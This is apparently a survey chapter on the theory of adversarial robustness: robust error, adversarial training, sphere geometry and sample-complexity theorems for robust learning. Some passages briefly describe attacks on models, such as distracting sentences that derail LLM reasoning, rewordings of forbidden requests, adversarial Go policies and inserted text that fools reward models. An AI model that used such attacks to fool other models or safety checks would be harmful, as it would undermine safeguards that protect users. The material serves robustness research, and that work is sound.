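# Theoretical reasons robustness might not emerge from scale

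## Robust error, adversarial training and the hope placed in scale

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Ordinary accuracy is how often the model is right on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Scale, meaning larger models, more training data and more computation, has very reliably raised ordinary accuracy. Whether it also brings robustness is a separate question, which researchers have studied through theorems about what learning algorithms can achieve and experiments on models of increasing size.

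Modern work on the subject starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. The changes were too small to see, yet AlexNet labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then shifted every pixel that way by the same tiny amount, equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network then labelled the panda a gibbon. They argued that small changes add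 up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ can move the output by $\epsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is large.

Irrelevant sentences can mislead a language model much as small pixel changes can mislead an image classifier. One problem in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) was to find the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin, given that the first two were heads. The answer is 7/128, but DeepSeek V3 answered 7/32 when the prompt included a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. On the stronger DeepSeek R1, three distracting sentences of this sort raised the error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three caused an error. That rate is low, but the same three sentences were used for every problem.

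### Two kinds of error

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $D$ for the distribution from which ordinary inputs come and $h$ for the model. The standard error is the probability of a mistake on an ordinary input:

$$\mathrm{er}(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq y\big].$$

For the robust error one first has to fix a perturbation set $U(x)$, the set of altered versions of $x$ that the adversary may choose from. With images the usual choice is every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some $\epsilon$. In the formulation of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, the robust error is then

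$$R_U(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some } z\in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq y\big].$$

The model fails on $x$ if it gets even one $z$ in $U(x)$ wrong, and further wrong answers in $U(x)$ don't increase the error. Robust error equals standard error when $U(x)$ contains only $x$, and is at least as high when $U(x)$ contains other inputs as well. The definition also assumes that the alterations don't change the right answer, which is easy to ensure for small pixel changes but much harder for paraphrases.

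The two numbers can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its standard error was 1.6%. When they let each pixel change by a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits legible to a person, the classifier got 99% wrong.

Experimenters estimate robust error by running an attack and counting its successes, because measuring it directly would mean checking all of $U(x)$. A published figure is therefore normally a lower bound on the true error. For example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. A related measure, the attack success rate, considers only the inputs a model first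 handled correctly and gives the share that an attack turns into failures.

The perturbation set specifies only what the adversary may change, while a threat model also specifies what the adversary knows and what resources it has. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the attacker plays legal moves against a fixed program and may run the program's network on any position but not read its weights. The paper also tracks the attacker's computation, because with unlimited computation an attacker could simply train a better Go player instead of exploiting a weakness in the program.

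For language models, even the perturbation set $U$ is a problem. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that a safety policy may let a judge decide whether a given rewording still makes the same forbidden request, but nobody can search all rewordings in advance. Most theorems assume $U$ is known, so they apply to a deployed chatbot only to the extent that the assumed $U$ resembles what attackers do.

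### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, puts an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} L(\theta, z, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, carried out in practice as a short search. Each step moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls it back into $U(x)$ if it has left. The outer minimum is normal training on whatever the attack found. With seven attack steps per update, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, this takes roughly eight times as much compute as ordinary training.

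Adversarial training does reduce error under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut one digit classifier's error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under the twenty-step attack was also adversarially trained. Its robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images, 87.3% compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

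Theorists study an idealized form of adversarial training called robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses, from a class of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, call RERM a formalization of adversarial training, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats the practical methods as heuristics for it. RERM assumes that training always finds the best model in the class and the worst perturbation of each example, so a proof that RERM works gives little assurance about real training runs. Even perfect searches would cover only the training set, and Montasser notes that adversarially trained models often have low robust error there and high robust error on new inputs.

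### What can be scaled

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training budget. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) traces the current interest in these laws to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which showed that parameter count, dataset size and training compute accurately predict a language model's loss. In 2022 a DeepMind team used the same approach to work out how best to split a fixed budget between model size and training time, and built the model Chinchilla on the result. The laws are power laws, so each tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by a roughly constant fraction. But this loss is an average over text like the training text. An input that turns up once in a billion draws contributes almost nothing to it, however badly the model handles that input, so the loss can fall smoothly while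 researchers learn little about the worst case.

"Scale" also covers several quantities that need to be distinguished. The number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute all belong to ordinary training. Here, "scale alone" means increasing these three without training against an adversary. Adversarial-training compute is the compute developers use to generate attacks and fit the model to them. Inference-time compute is the compute a finished model uses on a single input, for instance for longer reasoning or deeper search.

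There is already good reason to treat them separately. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested search systems that match queries to documents by learned vectors. It found no scaling law that fitted their adversarial robustness after ordinary training, but found a good fit after adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues judge that scaling up pretraining has brought "limited (if any)" gains in robustness, yet found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack on many tasks. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that this gain reverses when the intermediate reasoning steps are exposed, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust.

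### The hope

Wang and colleagues, whose attack beat a superhuman Go program, write that if gains in average-case performance carry over to the worst case, scaling models up would make them robust without any special effort.

There is a serious argument that scale could bring robustness. A network that mistakes a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon has presumably not learned what a panda is. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones. On that view, ordinary and adversarial errors both occur because the network hasn't learned the underlying concepts, and learning them would fix both. Goodfellow and colleagues also observed that a large enough network can at least represent a function that resists attack. People recognize pandas without being fooled by such alterations, so robust recognition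 seems possible.

In some recent measurements, larger models were also more robust to corrupted input. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) randomly split the input text into unusual tokens. On multilingual question answering, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters lost 14.65% of its performance, while one with 14 billion lost 10.84%. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) put wrong labels on some of the worked examples in a prompt. Among models competent at the task, those with more capacity tolerated a larger share of wrong labels.

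However, random re-cutting involves no adversary, and flipping labels is a rather blunt attack. Results differed when *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used a more targeted attack on three reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which score the answers of other models. Inserting sentences into the text fooled the larger models more often, and the 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust overall.

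### Rare errors close to everything

In high dimensions, an adversary can find errors close to typical inputs even when a model's error rate is almost zero. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a small network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space and had radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million fresh points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the right answer never changed. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

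The geometry behind this takes a few lines. Pick a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and look at one coordinate, its "height". The height follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for $n=500$, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator. Now suppose a model errs on 1% of the sphere, and suppose all its errors sit together in a cap around one pole. That arrangement keeps them as far as possible from everything else. A normal distribution has 1% of its mass beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so the cap begins at a height of about 0.10, and a typical point at height 0 is only 0.10 away from it. In general the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

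$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\mu$ is the standard error and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function.

If the adversary can move a point by 0.2, it can push every point above height −0.10 into the cap, which is about 98% of the sphere. A classifier with a standard error of 1% therefore has a robust error of at least 98%. Reducing the standard error ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only increases the average distance to the cap from 0.10 to 0.21, and the same adversary still succeeds on nearly 40% of points.

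This result leaves some support for the hope placed in scale. On the spheres, fewer ordinary errors do mean fewer adversarial ones, and with enough data Gilmer and colleagues trained one network, with an architecture suited to the task, to a perfect solution. But large reductions in ordinary error bring only small gains in robustness. Real images also differ from spheres. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, whereas a network they trained had 0.7% errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore leaves room for much more robustness than ordinary training delivers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

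### Four explanations and what they predict

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

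They call the four mutually exclusive, and for a single task and perturbation set that is fair. Different tasks could still have different answers.

If no robust classifier exists, no kind of scaling will help, and robust error should level off at the same floor with or without adversarial training. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a result of this type. When a class of inputs spreads over enough of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every member is close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Bubeck and colleagues answer that people seem to be robust classifiers of images with a low error rate. This seems a strong reply for tiny changes to natural images. The two spheres don't contradict it, because a classifier that measures the distance from the centre is robust on them.

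If the problem were a shortage of data, robust error would fall as the training set grows, but later than standard error does, and extra parameters or compute on a fixed dataset would help little. We would also expect robust error to be low on the training examples but high on new ones. Theorists have proved that robust learning needs more data than standard learning for particular distributions, although Hanneke and Shaeiri show that this difference vanishes in the worst case over all distributions.

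Bubeck and colleagues lean towards the view that computation is the obstacle. They construct a task that is easy to learn non-robustly and can be learned robustly from few examples, but that a broad family of efficient algorithms cannot learn robustly. If computation is the obstacle, standard error keeps improving with scale while robust error hardly changes. More data does not help, and a tenfold increase in compute helps very little because the compute required grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. On a plot, this would be hard to distinguish from the case where no robust classifier exists. If anything, such as a person, performs the task robustly, then a robust classifier does exist.

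If the right algorithm is missing, changing the training method should sharply increase robustness even when model size and data stay fixed, while scaling the wrong method should give small or erratic gains. Evidence that scaled-up adversarial training produces much more robustness than scale alone would at least partly support this explanation. There was plenty of room for a better method in 2018. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the best defence had below 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under very small perturbations, compared with more than 95% for ordinary classifiers on clean images.

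The list omits the possibility that models are too small, which is the explanation most favourable to the hope placed in scale. Mądry and colleagues had already given a reason to take this possibility seriously. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the small boxes of allowed alterations around them. A boundary that goes around every box has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity to represent it. Extra parameters should therefore clearly help when training aims to reduce robust error. With ordinary training, a larger network could represent the better boundary, but the objective would not push it to do so.

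## Theorems on how much data robust learning needs

If a shortage of data explains adversarial examples, there should be tasks where a few training examples are enough for low standard error but low robust error requires many more. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

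### Two overlapping clouds of points

An input is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given the label, the input is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know and $g$ consists of $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each class is therefore a round cloud, one with its centre at $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues give $\theta$ the length $\sqrt d$ and set $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. With $c = 1/2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the noise in each coordinate is then five times as large as the signal. One coordinate is nearly useless for guessing the label, but 10,000 of them together are enough.

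A linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and uses its sign as the predicted label. Suppose the learner has a single example $(x_1, y_1)$ and uses $w = y_1x_1$ as its weights. These weights equal $\theta$ plus noise of size $\sigma$ in every coordinate, so they are mostly noise. On a new input, the signal still moves the score in the right direction by about $w\cdot\theta \approx d$. The noise in the new input adds a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2 \approx \sigma^2\sqrt d = c^2 d$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $w$. The signal is therefore about $1/c^2$ standard deviations in any high dimension. For $c = 1/2$ that is four standard deviations, and the classifier errs on fewer than one input in 10,000.

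Now let an adversary shift each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. The best attack is the one Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda: move every coordinate against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by

$$\epsilon\,\big(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|\big) = \epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The classifier typically withstands the attack only if this reduction is less than its margin of $d$. With weights from one example, the average $|w_i|$ is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma \approx 0.8\sigma$, so the adversary can reduce the margin by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d$. Since $\sigma$ grows with the dimension, this reduction eventually exceeds the margin for any fixed positive $\epsilon$.

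More examples help because they reduce the noise in the weights. Averaging $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples gives $w = \theta + (\sigma/\sqrt n)\,g$, with the same signal and $\sqrt n$ times less noise. As long as the noise still dominates, the adversary can take away about $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$, which is less than the margin $d$ once

$$n > \tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\,c^2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

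The number of examples needed for robust learning therefore grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. With $\epsilon = 1/4$ and $c = 1/2$, the break-even point is about one example when $d = 10^4$ and about 100 when $d = 10^8$, and reaching 1% robust error takes somewhat more. Standard learning still needs only one example. At $d = 10^8$, the adversary can move the one-example classifier's score by about ten times its margin, so the classifier is almost perfect on ordinary inputs but fails on practically every attacked one.

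Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for any $\epsilon$ up to $1/4$, averaging a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples brings the robust error to 1% or less. When $\epsilon$ is below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough, even against the adversary. A very robust classifier exists for every $\epsilon$ up to $1/4$, because with the weights $w = \theta$ the adversary can remove only $\epsilon d$ from a margin of $d$. The only difficulty is finding $\theta$ accurately enough.

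Averaging is also an ordinary learning method that involves no adversary during training. In this model, scale alone does eventually produce robustness, but this takes far more data than achieving low standard error.

### Why a cleverer algorithm doesn't help

One might suspect that averaging is simply a poor method for robust learning. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound for every learning algorithm, whatever its architecture and however much computation it uses. If

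$$n \le c'\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a suitable constant $c'$, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$. Always answering $+1$ gives a robust error of one half, so below this number of examples learning achieves practically nothing against the adversary.

The proof draws $\theta$ at random. The $n$ training examples give a best guess $\mu$ for $\theta$, with some uncertainty around it. If no coordinate of $\mu$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the adversary can subtract $\mu$ from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. Given only the training data, both classes then appear to come from the same distribution centred at zero, so no classifier learned from that data can separate them. A typical coordinate of $\mu$ has size $\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, and the largest of $d$ such coordinates is bigger by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\log d}$. The attack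 therefore works as long as $n$ is below roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/\log d$, which explains the logarithm in the bound.

This adversary needs to know the training data but not the classifier. One fixed shift per class defeats any model trained on those examples. Researchers had often seen adversarial examples made for one network fool another, and the Gaussian model reproduces this without neural networks.

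The bound averages over all possible directions of $\theta$, so a learner with prior knowledge of the direction could learn from less data. Schmidt and colleagues point out that convolutional layers already build some knowledge about images into a network. They also acknowledge that real images may have much less noise relative to signal than their clouds do. The proof shows that such gaps can occur, but for these reasons it would be a mistake to plug a photograph's pixel count into the $\sqrt d$ formula.

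### A task where one processing step removes the gap

The same paper has a second model in which each coordinate of $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. As in the first model, one example suffices for a standard error of 1%, but linear classifiers need about $\sqrt d$ examples (up to a logarithm) to be robust, even to shifts as small as $\tau$. For shifts above $3\tau$, no linear classifier has a small robust error.

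But a slightly non-linear classifier, which rounds each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ before computing the score, does far better. Any shift smaller than 1 leaves the sign of each coordinate unchanged, so rounding undoes the attack, and one example is enough for low robust error as well. The linear classifier's need for more data in this second task therefore came from the choice of model. Two tasks that are equally easy in the ordinary sense can thus differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$ in the data they need for robustness.

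Schmidt and colleagues had MNIST in mind, because most pixels in its handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white. When they replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The original network could have learned these thresholds, so the change only reduced its capacity. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take a wide range of values.

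### Shrinking real datasets

To see whether real images behave like the clouds, they trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits. For each subset size, they kept the best result across several network sizes and several attack strengths during training, so that the results would reflect the dataset rather than one particular network. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more examples than reaching it on clean images. SVHN was large enough for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack to level off, and clean accuracy did so with far fewer examples.

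The clearest sign of a data shortage came from experiments on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy under attack on new images was only 47%. The same network generalized well on clean images. If the network had been too small, or if no classifier could withstand the attack, it would have failed on the training images too.

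These results are consistent with the data explanation but don't establish it. A gap between training and test performance shows that the training set isn't enough for this algorithm to learn a robust classifier, but the thresholding experiment suggests that the same images might be enough for another algorithm.

### The extra data don't need labels

In the Gaussian model, the additional examples needed for robust learning can be unlabelled, which is useful because labels are the expensive part of most image datasets. Two groups proved this at almost the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) showed that one labelled example and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved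 a similar theorem for a version of the task in which ordinary learning needs $n_0$ labelled examples.

The method in both cases is self-training. The learner builds a rough classifier from the labelled data, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then averages as before. If a share $p$ of the guesses is right, the average is about $(2p-1)\theta$ plus noise, so wrong guesses shrink the signal but barely change its direction. The classifier uses only the direction of its weights, and the noise shrinks as the unlabelled set grows. In the theorem of Carmon and colleagues, the rough classifier may be wrong a third of the time. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also concludes that, for a Gaussian mixture, enough unlabelled data make robust learning almost as easy as standard learning.

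There is an intuitive reason to expect this beyond the Gaussian case. Uesato and colleagues split robust error into errors on the original input and changes in the model's prediction within the perturbation set. Only the first part depends on the correct label, and the second was much larger in the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

Experimental results closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 training images and discarded those of 32,000 others. Adversarial training on the 4,000 alone gave 32.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding the unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and restoring all the labels raised it only to 55.5%. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images without labels and gained 4 to 10 percentage points in robust accuracy. Using the true labels added at most one more point.

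Carmon and colleagues also collected 500,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 from a much larger collection of web images. A network adversarially trained with these images reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for a leading method that used only the labelled images. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 89.7% against 84.9%. But when they used the same images for ordinary self-training, accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack.

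That last figure is important for judging whether scale alone can produce robustness. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning becomes robust once it has enough data. On CIFAR-10, however, increasing the number of images more than tenfold did not improve robustness unless the training was adversarial. Either ordinary training needs far more data still, or ordinary training of a deep network differs from averaging in a way that the Gaussian model omits. The second explanation seems more likely, because adversarial training produced considerable robustness from the same images.

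Unlabelled data also have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues analysed a case in which only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs carries signal and the rest is noise. Self-training still works, but it needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs, and therefore $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs in total. If only one image in ten is useful, for example, it needs a hundred times as many images.

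More data can even widen one kind of gap. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared a linear classifier trained against an adversary with one trained normally, and measured how much worse the first did on *unperturbed* inputs. Let each coordinate have signal $\mu_0$ and noise $\sigma_0$. If the adversary's $\epsilon$ is larger than $\mu_0$, it can cancel the signal in every coordinate, and the gap grows with every additional example. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, the gap grows at first and later shrinks to zero. It keeps growing at least until

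$$n = \max\Big\{\tfrac32,\; 2\log\tfrac{1}{1-\epsilon/\mu_0}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma_0}{\mu_0}\Big)^2 .$$

With the values used above for $d = 10^8$ (signal 1, noise 50 and $\epsilon = 1/4$), that is 3,750 examples. Chen and colleagues measure loss on clean inputs, so the theorem doesn't imply that robust error rises with more data. But a developer who watches only clean performance could see adversarial training fall further behind as the dataset grows, though only temporarily if the adversary is weak.

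### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

The results so far concern particular distributions. A more general question is how many examples are enough for every distribution on which some classifier in a given class does well.

Bubeck and colleagues gave an early and encouraging answer. Suppose the true task is one of a known family, every task in the family has a robust classifier, and $N$ candidate classifiers cover them all. If the robust error of the right candidate is at most $\delta$, then a number of examples of order

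$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log N$$

is enough to find one with robust error at most $\delta+\delta'$. The method is RERM, applied so that neither class is neglected. The chance that a bad candidate looks good on $n$ examples falls exponentially with $n$, so a number of examples proportional to $\log N$ eliminates all the bad ones at once. They extend this to infinite families, including data that come close to the output of a generative neural network.

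Bubeck and colleagues offered this theorem as evidence against the data explanation. Schmidt's task amounts to choosing among about $2^d$ possible values of $\theta$, and the logarithm of $2^d$ is of order $d$, so order $d$ examples suffice. That is consistent with the lower bound of roughly $\sqrt d$. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as too much data, since an amount proportional to $d$ is small compared with an exponential amount but large compared with the one example needed without robustness. The theorem also gives no practical way to search through $2^d$ candidates.

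A more general theory requires a measure of richness that works for infinite classes, usually the VC dimension. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some classifier in the class produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate some sets of three points in all eight possible ways, but they cannot shatter any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, also called halfspaces, have VC dimension $d+1$, or $d$ if the boundary has to pass through the origin.

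In ordinary learning, the VC dimension determines how much data is needed. If a class has VC dimension $v$ and contains a perfect classifier, order $v/\eta$ examples are enough to reach a standard error of $\eta$, and for some distributions every learner needs that many. Choosing any classifier in the class that makes no training errors is nearly optimal.

Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that this last statement fails for robust learning. Their construction starts with $m$ inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, all with the correct label $+$. For every subset of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that answers $+$ everywhere except at one hidden point in the perturbation set of each input in the subset. No two classifiers share a hidden point, so their errors never coincide and the VC dimension of the class is at most 1. Yet the classifiers' *robust* errors can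 form any pattern on the $m$ inputs, so checking a classifier on some of them gives no information about the others.

Every *proper* learner, meaning one that must pick its answer from the class, fails on a variant of this class. For any number of training examples, there is a version on which the learner's robust error exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$, even though the class contains a classifier with no robust errors. RERM is a proper learner, so even perfectly executed adversarial training can fail here, no matter how much data it has.

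A majority vote can avoid this problem. In the first construction, at most one classifier is wrong at any given point, so a majority vote among any three is right everywhere, even if an adversary can fool each of the three on many inputs. The vote is not in the class, so a learner that outputs it is improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their bound on the number of examples was weak, though, because it was proportional to $v\cdot v^*$, up to logarithms, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, obtained by swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. The dual dimension can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, which for $v = 20$ is about two million.

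### Removing the exponential factor by voting

For seven years nobody knew whether that exponential factor was necessary. In August 2026, Montasser reduced the bound on the robust error after $n$ examples to a constant times $v/n$, which is linear in the VC dimension. The method is bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s. It draws many random samples from the training set with replacement, runs RERM on each and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

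Bagging works because it limits how well the adversary can tailor an alteration to the classifier. An adversary who sees a single classifier can pick an alteration that fools it, but an adversary facing a vote needs one alteration that fools half the voters at once. Montasser proves that for most inputs, no single alteration fools more than a small share of the classifiers that RERM would produce from random training sets. With bagging, the dual dimension affects only the number of classifiers to train, and Montasser shows that in general no learner can succeed with fewer calls to RERM.

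In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same result with a different form of bagging. Their proof is short enough to give here. They keep each training example with probability one half, run RERM on what remains, and take the majority vote over all $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ examples. Assume that some classifier in the class is robustly right on all $m$. Let $q$ be the number of examples $i$ on which an adversary can fool the vote formed from the other examples. For each of these, fix one altered input $z_i$ that fools that vote. The proof shows that $q \le 60v$, however large $m$ is.

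The first step shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. The vote without example $i$ is wrong at $z_i$, so at least half of the $2^{m-1}$ classifiers in it are wrong there. These make up at least a quarter of all $2^m$ classifiers. Since this holds for each of the $q$ examples, the classifiers are wrong on at least a quarter of the points $z_i$ on average. Therefore at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier that is wrong on at least a fifth of the points.

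The second step shows that the same pattern of errors cannot come up very often. A class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of right and wrong answers on $q$ points when $q \ge v$, a standard fact known as Sauer's lemma. So one particular pattern, with at least $q/5$ errors, must come from at least $2^m/\big(16\,(eq/v)^v\big)$ subsets. But RERM on a subset that contains example $i$ returns a classifier that is right on the whole of $U(x_i)$, including $z_i$. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore have left out all of the $q/5$ or more examples on which it shows an error, and at most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of all subsets does that. Putting the two counts together gives

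$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v .$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$. The inequality fails once $q$ reaches $60v$.

A left-out example is statistically equivalent to a new one, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most about $60v/m$. With $v = 100$ and 600,000 examples, that is 1%. The proof uses only the fact that a classifier trained on an example is right on all its allowed alterations, so the bound holds for every $U$, regardless of the size and shape of the perturbation sets.

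Hanneke and Shaeiri also treat the case where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. On the order of $v/\eta^2$ examples suffice to come within $\eta$ of the best robust error in the class, again the same as in ordinary learning. They conclude that robust learning in the distribution-free setting needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

This is a strong theorem, and it removes one general reason for pessimism. But it is less useful for training large networks today. The VC dimension of such a network is usually larger than its training set, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires each voter to be a perfect RERM solution, and it applies to a vote, while developers normally deploy a single model. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce *robust overfitting*, in which continued adversarial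 training lowers the robust loss on the training set but worsens robustness on new inputs. This seems well worth testing, since the voters can be trained in parallel.

### How both results can be true

Halfspaces show that Schmidt's theorem, which appears to imply that robustness requires extra data, is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's, which appears to imply that it doesn't. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) proved that for halfspaces and the usual norm-bounded attacks, a version of the VC dimension that accounts for the adversary equals the ordinary one. This answered a question Schmidt and colleagues had left open by showing that, for a fixed target error, order $d$ examples are enough with or without an adversary, and for halfspaces the learner doesn't need to take a vote.

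The two clouds are an easy distribution for halfspaces. Ordinary learning needs one example there and robust learning needs order $\sqrt d$, whereas both need order $d$ on the worst distribution. At $d = 10^8$, ignoring constants, that means 1 example for ordinary learning on the clouds, 10,000 for robust learning on the clouds, and 100,000,000 for either in the worst case. The distribution-free theorem compares the worst-case requirements, which are equal, while Schmidt's theorem compares the requirements on the clouds.

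The lower sample requirements for easy distributions are probably more relevant than the worst-case bounds for predicting what happens as models scale. Networks learn to classify ordinary images from far fewer examples than a worst-case bound would require, so natural images must be easy in some such sense. The distribution-free theory doesn't guarantee that they are equally easy for robust learning, and the SVHN curves suggest that they aren't. The theory does guarantee that, for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed for robust learning never exceeds the ordinary worst case by more than a constant factor. More data can therefore make up the shortage in principle, if the learner uses the data in the right way. Later experiments have tested how far this holds for image classifiers with much larger training sets.

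### Accepting a small share of failures

Relaxing the robustness requirement can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts an input as a failure only if more than a share $\rho$ of the allowed alterations fool the model, rather than if any of them does. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops the same idea as a compromise between average-case and worst-case performance. For some classes of problems, this relaxed goal needs no more examples than ordinary learning for any $\rho > 0$, while full adversarial robustness can require arbitrarily many.

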